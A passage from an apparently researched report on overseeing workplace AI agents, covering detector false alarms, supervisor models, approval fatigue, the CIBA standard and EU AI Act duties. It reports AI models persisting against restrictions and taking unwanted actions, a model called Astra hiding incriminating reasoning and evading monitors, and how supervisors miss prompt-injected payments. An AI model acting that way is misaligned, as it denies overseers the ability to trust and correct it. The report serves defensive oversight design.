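so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Catching all ten harmful actions would barely change that. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of what it was.

Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the argument in intrusion detection to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and says the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate must be. Specialists commit the fallacy too. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later attributed to the base rate.

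They concluded that it is better to let analysts sift through false alarms than to miss real attacks. Whether that is right depends on how many false alarms there are and who has to deal with them. If the wholesaler's twenty agents take 20,000 actions a night at the same rates, it gets about 20 false alarms a night and a real one every five nights, which a security team could just about manage. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes but interrupts an employee who did nothing wrong, and that users soon stop trusting a detector that does this often.

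### What narrows the gap

A company can improve the odds by changing what the detector checks. The figures below use the same error rates. They are based on the assumption that each of the ten harmful actions happens in a different run and moves money, changes records or sends data outside the company.

| What the detector judges | Number a day | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
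|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| Whole runs of 50 actions | 20,000 | 20 | 9.9 | 33% |
| Only consequential actions | 10,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Watching only consequential actions is the simplest change, but the company has to decide in advance which actions those are, and it will miss harm from any it leaves out.

Judging whole runs can also reveal harm that is visible only in the sequence. For example, opening a contract and emailing a haulier are both normal, but doing both straight after reading an email that asks for the buyer's notes is not. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a method that flags a faulty sequence and looks for the step that went wrong, so that the agent can return to that step instead of starting again. The error rates might change, however, because a long run gives a detector more evidence but also more to misread.

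Simple fixed rules can catch some likely failures, but a company has to test them. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a monitor stopped an agent when it looked likely to answer wrongly. Stopping at the second tool error worked well, since 85 per cent of those tasks would have gone wrong, compared with 56 per cent overall. Another rule stopped the agent if its answer contained a number that appeared in none of its data. Only 24 per cent of those stops were justified, partly because the rule counted list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. In one test, the monitor as a whole did worse than stopping at random.

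### A second AI as supervisor

Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice on technology, calls AI systems that supervise agents "guardian agents". Gartner (2025) describes three uses for them. Reviewers check what an AI system produces, monitors track its actions for a person or another system to follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions while the agent is working.

Gartner predicts that guardian agents will make up at least 10 to 15 per cent of the market for agentic AI by 2030. It published its first guide to the market in February 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026), and its analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2026) that any company adopting agents needs guardian agents. Gartner's public announcement gives no figures on how well they work, and the firm benefits when clients need a new category explained. The Australian Signals Directorate, which has nothing to sell, also recommends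 a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy.

The best public measurements come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result because it makes the Claude models. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a supervisor for its coding agent. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, because these actions are harmless or easy to undo. Other actions go to a second model, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about those it would block.

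The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding the longer reasoning cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Applied to the 10,000 consequential actions above, the full system would raise about 40 false alarms and 8 correct ones. The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

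In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the supervisor detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. At the wholesaler, a supervisor would make the same mistake if it took Tom's "sort out the haulier" as permission to send the contract.

Anthropic limits the disruption from false alarms by returning each refusal to the agent with a reason, so that the agent can try something safer. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, the software escalates to a person. This also gives extra attempts to an agent that persists with an unsafe action. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting past the check, at least one of three would succeed 43 per cent of the time.

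Later tests had better results. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the supervisor blocked 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands, far more than human testers shown the same commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system and suggested changes, after which the miss rate on its synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In a prompt injection test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its recent models with the supervisor on. Only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average with it off, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves.

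The supervisor does worse on harder cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which permitted and forbidden targets were deliberately easy to confuse. The supervisor missed 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what was permitted. This is a second-hand account of an artificial test, and the figure isn't comparable with the 17 per cent. However, vague instructions are common in offices too. Anthropic says its supervisor should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

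### When the supervisor has the same faults

A supervisor is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose 2 per cent of malicious emails fool the invoice agent, and the supervisor misses 17 per cent of the harmful actions that follow. If the two fail independently, about one malicious email in 300 gets past both. If every email that fools the agent also fools the supervisor, one in 50 gets through, the same as with no supervisor.

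*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors tend to coincide, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Buying the supervising model from a different company than the agent's should therefore help, but the benefit may shrink as models improve.

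Adding more supervisors may not help much either, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

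These experiments tested answers to questions, whereas a supervisor does a different job from the agent it watches and can see different material. Anthropic's supervisor sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the documents it reads. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade it, and text hidden in an invoice never reaches the supervisor. Giving the two models different information may well make them more independent than choosing models from different companies. A fixed payment cap is a further check that doesn't share either model's faults.

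### OpenAI's experience with its own agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the company checked tens of millions of runs, which produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is few enough to investigate, and many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is reassuring, but it covers only behaviour that somebody noticed.

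A model designed to work alone for very long periods proved harder to supervise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains that during limited internal use the model kept trying when it met restrictions, and took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI then paused access to the model. Individual steps could look acceptable while the full sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

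OpenAI restored limited access after training the model further and adding a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

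The improvement is hard to measure because the report gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. The first version also interrupted people more than necessary, and OpenAI has been adjusting it. Still, monitoring limited use revealed a problem that testing had missed, which is a good argument for introducing agents gradually.

Some monitors, including OpenAI's, also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. When models cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment, the conflict between their orders usually came up in their reasoning but seldom in their reports.

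In September, however, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was less dependable for monitoring than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating, and in some tests it evaded the monitors. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade them. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model, and the company treats monitoring as a backup to training the model to behave well. Several outside researchers told Fortune (2026) that they feared a change in how developers build models could eventually make the reasoning unreadable across the industry.

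The wholesaler should keep the agent's reasoning in its logs while it remains informative, but alarms about payments should instead rely on the accounting system's record of who was paid, which is much harder for the agent to influence.

### Staff in the logs

An agent's log also records information about people. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring users' prompts as well as agents' actions. If an employee asks the agent to move her approvals because she has a hospital appointment, the log will include the appointment. If the agent has access to a shared mailbox, its log will also contain messages from people who have never used the agent, such as a supplier's clerk complaining about her manager.

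The Directorate warns that agent systems attract attackers because they collect prompts, company data and keys in one place. A detailed log can add another copy of all three, so the scaffold should remove passwords and keys before it saves anything.

The wholesaler could keep two logs. The first, an index listing the run number, time, tool, account and result, would contain little private information, so the company could keep it for years. The second could hold the full text of messages and documents in an encrypted store for 90 days. Only an investigator with a stated reason could open it, and each access would be recorded. If unpaid suppliers usually complain within 60 days, 90 days would be long enough to investigate most false payments, but not a leaked price that nobody notices until the next year's negotiations.

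Hiding messages from the supervisor would protect staff further. But when Anthropic tried a version that was given only the agent's actions, it blocked things users had plainly asked for, although it missed the fewest dangerous actions. If an outside company runs the supervisor, that company will also receive the messages the supervisor needs.

Anthropic's study of real sessions used only accounts that had opted in to having their data analysed. Consent means less at work, because Priya can't easily refuse to use the system that pays invoices. The wholesaler would do better to tell her exactly what the log contains and to keep the log out of appraisals and HRM scores. If she expects every clumsy question to count against her, she may paste the invoice into a chatbot on her own phone, and the wholesaler will have no log of that.

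## Human approval and responsibility for what agents do

A log helps only if somebody acts on it, and reading it the next morning is too late for an irrecoverable payment. The wholesaler may therefore want a person involved before a payment is made. The Five Eyes guidance calls for human approval of high-impact actions, and most other frameworks for agents include something similar. How much this protects the company depends on what the person can do in the time available.

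### Three ways to involve a person

A person can approve or reject each action before the agent takes it, which is often called having a "human in the loop". A person can also watch the agent work and step in if something looks wrong, or let it work alone and review what it did afterwards.

TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality. For that, the person needs time, information, competence and the power to stop the agent. At the wholesaler, those needs would look like this:

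| Need | Approving each payment | Watching the agent | Reviewing the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes per request | Attention for as long as the agent runs | Enough hours to read a useful sample |
| Information | The invoice, the order and any recent change of bank details | A live view of what the agent is doing | The full log |
| Competence | Recognising a false invoice | Recognising trouble in a half-finished job | Tracing a bad payment to its cause |
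| Power to stop | A "no" blocks the payment | A button halts the agent within seconds | Staff can reverse the action or suspend the agent |

A clerk whose screen shows only "Pay haulier £1,200?" can stop the payment but has no information to judge it by. Someone monitoring an agent as it works also has to react quickly. If the agent is entering the wrong bank details in 600 supplier records an hour, and she takes a minute to notice and stop it, ten more suppliers will have the wrong details. Next-day review suits actions that staff can still reverse by then.

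### The staff that 200 agents would need

Suppose a larger company has 200 agents, each of which asks for approval 50 times a day, and a reviewer spends one minute on each request.

200 × 50 × 1 minute = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours

That is a full day's work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts, with no breaks. If the agents also run at weekends, reviewing takes about 1,167 hours a week, which is 40 hours each for 29 people, not allowing for holidays.

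Staffing is harder when requests also arrive at night. If requests are spread evenly over 24 hours, about seven arrive every minute. Seven reviewers on duty around the clock could just keep up, but they would be busy 99 per cent of the time, so whenever several requests arrived together, a queue would form and take a long time to clear. Nine reviewers on duty would keep waits shorter, but filling the shifts would take about 38 employees.

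A reviewer might need five minutes rather than one to open an invoice, compare it with the order and ring the supplier. The company would then need 104 reviewers for the day shift alone. If it hired three, each would have less than nine seconds per request.

The wholesaler's twenty agents would need only about two full-time reviewers at the same rate. The wholesaler could afford them, but clerks who press "approve" all day may not stay attentive for long.

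### What people do with permission requests

The best figures on how often people approve an agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic at first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because approving nearly all requests is correct if nearly all of them are harmless.

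Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Security writers call this decline approval fatigue.

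The testers were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so engineers protecting their employer's systems would probably do better. The people who reached 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check in its own product. But even if engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

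On these figures, a tired approver also adds little to an automated check. Anthropic's check let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Over-reliance on automation can lead people to approve bad requests even when they aren't fatigued. A clerk who gets only three requests a day may approve a false one because the last 500 were fine. Sending her fewer requests would reduce fatigue but do little to correct this misplaced trust.

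Some users turn approval requests off. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. A company that asks its staff for approval too often may therefore end up with less oversight than one that asks occasionally.

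### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. New users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in around 9 per cent, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.

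Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise agents, only differently. That is plausible, but most interruptions had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many harmful actions people catch.

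The typical turn also lasted only about 45 seconds, so many users were probably still at the keyboard. Even the longest one in a thousand turns lasted around 45 minutes. But the wholesaler's invoice agent runs all night, while the clerk who could press the stop button is asleep.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, but the share fell from 87 per cent on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex. The figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and could see only part of each customer's system. A person may also have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

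### When output grows faster than review

Programmers have long reviewed each other's work. A developer submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the main code. Coding agents have made this practice harder to keep up.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

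The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a substantive review (one with a written comment) fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The number of pull requests without human review grew even more than their share. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, 11 had no human review. By April 2026, those 100 had become 310, of which about 99 had none. The number with a substantive review also rose, from about 39 to 65, but more slowly than the total number of pull requests.

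In the study, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, perhaps because automated review caught enough of the mistakes. But He and colleagues point out that this measure of quality misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, and they describe the change in the review figures without claiming that AI caused it.

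Other research on code review is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations. The review rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it.

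Reviewers don't always approve AI's work without careful checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. In He's company, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review into the main code. People can still review carefully, but the company had run short of the time this takes.

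Organisations that drop approvals during the work and check the result instead lose part of the saved effort to extra review. Anthropic says that business customers who let its automated check handle permissions produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, and somebody has to review those too.

### Asking less often and more usefully

The most obvious remedy is to require human approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to the 10,000 daily requests above, the company would have 80 left to review each day, and two people could spend ten minutes on each.

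That is a large improvement, but the 0.8 per cent comes mostly from agents doing other kinds of work, and software development alone accounts for nearly half of the sample. An agent that pays suppliers takes irreversible actions every night. Like monitoring, the rule also misses harm from actions the company didn't think to include.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who decides what to check himself based on who the work affects. He leaves all of his own coding to the automated check, but when the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. The wholesaler could use a similar rule for anything that leaves the company.

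It could also group related requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people read a plan more closely than they read yet another command in a long series. Tom might get one list of tomorrow's payments at four o'clock, with new payees and changed bank details at the top. An "approve all" button would be dangerous, because a thief needs only one fraudulent payment among sixty to get through. Tom should therefore decide on each payment with changed details separately, and the accounting system should pay exactly what was on the list and nothing the agent added later.

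The route that a request takes matters too. If an agent controls the computer on which the approval box appears, it may be able to click "yes" itself. CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, moves the decision to another device:

1. The agent's program asks the company's authorisation server for permission and names the person who has to give it.
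2. The server sends a prompt to that person's phone.
3. She proves her identity on the phone and accepts or refuses.
4. If she accepts, the server issues a token for the action. If she doesn't answer in time, the request expires.

The agent never handles her password and can't press the button for her. But CIBA can't make her read the prompt, and if the agent writes the text, a hijacked agent can disguise a payment to a thief as "haulier, monthly invoice". The accounting system should supply the payee, the account number and the amount from its own records. It should also limit how many prompts the agent can trigger, or an attacker could keep sending them until she taps "accept" to make them stop.

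Another approach is to give an agent more freedom as it builds up a good record. After 300 payments without a mistake, the wholesaler could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, since an agent with a higher rate would probably have made a mistake by then. At ten payments a night, that takes a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 payments, or ten months, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model before then, which should restart the count. A clean record on £40 stationery invoices is also little evidence that the agent can handle £4,000 freight disputes, and no evidence that it can resist an attack nobody has tried yet.

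Finally, the wholesaler can test the reviewers. Each month it might mix twenty false requests in with the real ones, after setting the payment system to reject them whatever the reviewer decides. If a clerk catches eighteen, the approval step is working. If she catches three, roughly the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the company should change the number of requests or the screen before blaming her. The law firm DLA Piper similarly advises companies to record and analyse cases where staff override a system, and to use them to improve it.

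There is no strong evidence that any of these remedies works in an accounts department. Asking for approval less often is the most likely to help, because reviewers don't have time to check every request carefully.

### When nobody answers

An always-on agent will sooner or later need approval while everyone is asleep. If it asks Tom at 02:15 to approve a £4,200 payment and he doesn't reply, the payment should wait. If silence counted as consent after an hour, a thief could get a fraudulent invoice paid by sending it at night.

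Claude Code normally turns to the user after its automated check has refused several actions. When it runs without a screen there is no user to ask, so the software ends the whole process, as Anthropic explains. That is safe but a little crude for an invoice agent, which could set one payment aside and carry on with the others. A reasonable set of rules would be:

- The agent holds the action, records why, and continues with work that doesn't depend on it.
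- It doesn't look for another way to make the payment, or ask one manager after another until somebody agrees.
- If a deadline is close, the system alerts a second person whom the company chose in advance.
- The request expires after a fixed time, and the system checks the facts again before anyone sees a new one.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause damage. If the agent has closed a supplier's old record but not yet opened the new one, the supplier disappears from the register until morning. The accounting system should make both changes or neither.

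Waiting for human approval can be dangerous. If a security agent finds a laptop spreading malicious software at three in the morning, the company won't want the agent to wait until nine to act. The company can authorise it in advance to disconnect the laptop, which is easy to reverse, but not to erase it. For anything more drastic than disconnecting, the company has to pay someone to be on call to give approval. If the work isn't worth that expense, the agent probably shouldn't do it at night.

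### One harmful payment

Suppose Marta has left and Tom now owns the invoice agent. A thief writes from a haulier's hacked mailbox with new bank details, and the agent enters them in the register. Two weeks later Priya asks the agent to pay the haulier's £4,800 invoice. The amount is above Priya's limit, so the request goes to Asha, a finance manager. Asha's phone shows the haulier's name and the amount but not the recent change of account. It is her 140th request of the day. She approves it, and the thief gets the money.

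At least five parties had a hand in this, and each controlled something different.

| Party | What they controlled | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Priya, who gave the task | The instruction | She knew about the odd email and didn't mention it |
| Asha, the approver | Yes or no to this payment | The prompt showed the new account and she ignored it |
| Tom, the owner | The agent's permissions, tests and reviews | He knew it could edit bank details and left it that way |
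| The wholesaler, their employer | Staffing, the approval screen and the accounting system | It sent Asha 140 requests without the facts she needed |
| The supplier of the agent | The product and what it promised about it | It said that the agent verified new bank details, and this was untrue |

On these facts, Priya did nothing wrong and Asha did very little wrong. Tom should explain his part, but the wholesaler is mostly at fault because it designed an approval step that couldn't work.

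Asha is still the easiest person to blame, because her name is on the approval. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A human operator can end up taking the blame to protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact to protect the driver. TechDispatch cites her idea when it warns companies not to use a human overseer to deflect responsibility for what a system does.

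Blame inside the company is also separate from who bears the loss. The haulier hasn't received its £4,800 and can probably still claim it from the wholesaler, though a court might take the hacked mailbox into account. Whether the wholesaler can recover anything from the agent's supplier depends largely on their contract, and software contracts often limit what the supplier has to pay.

### The law so far

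A company can't easily escape liability by blaming its software. In the best-known early case, Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer, Mr Moffatt, wrong information about the airline's bereavement travel policy after his grandmother died in November 2022. He brought a claim before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which ruled in 2024 that the airline owed him a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and had failed to do so.

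McMillan's *A Word of Caution* recounts how Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. According to the law firm Lerners, the total award was $812.02.

The case is a useful warning, but its scope is narrow. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind the courts. The chatbot only gave out information and didn't move money or sign anything. The tribunal decided only what the airline owed its customer, and left open how a company should divide blame between its staff and its supplier.

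The EU AI Act sets more specific duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 26*, published by the European Commission, requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk under the Act, and report serious incidents immediately. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

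Deployers also have to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. A company that deletes the full text of its agents' messages after 90 days to protect staff privacy would need to check whether those messages count as part of the logs.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a system to be designed so that the people in charge can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for relying too readily on what a system produces. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

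These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

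An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, because paying invoices isn't among the listed areas. The same agent could become high-risk if the wholesaler also used it to rank job applicants, since the classification depends on a system's intended purpose and how the company uses it.

The Act requires "necessary support" for overseers but doesn't say how many requests one person may handle. A reviewer with nine seconds per request hardly has that support, but nobody knows yet how regulators will judge such cases. A sensible company would address its reviewers' workload before 2027.

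### Control for the owner, or only blame

Every approach to managing agents includes naming an owner. When the register lists that owner, investigators know whom to call and someone receives the reminder when a review is due, but the listing doesn't stop an agent from making a payment.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that point to an organisational chart when asked how they meet the duty to assign oversight, and assume that this is enough. The chart shows who holds the job, but not whether they have the training, time or authority to do it.

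The wholesaler can check whether Tom has any control over the agent by asking what he could do on an ordinary night. Can he suspend it from home without permission? Can he refuse when the sales director wants to give it access to customer records? Does anyone tell him when the supplier changes the model? If the answers are no, he will take the blame for other people's decisions.

Time is the easiest of these to overlook. If Tom owns 40 agents and has two hours a week for them, each gets three minutes. The company could cap the number of agents per owner, or count the work as part of his job and remove some of his other duties.

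An owner who has real control over an agent can fairly be held responsible for how he uses that control. If Tom can see that the agent edits bank details and has the power to stop it, but does nothing for six months, it is reasonable to hold him to account. If he asks for a second reviewer and the finance director refuses, the register should record her refusal next to his name.
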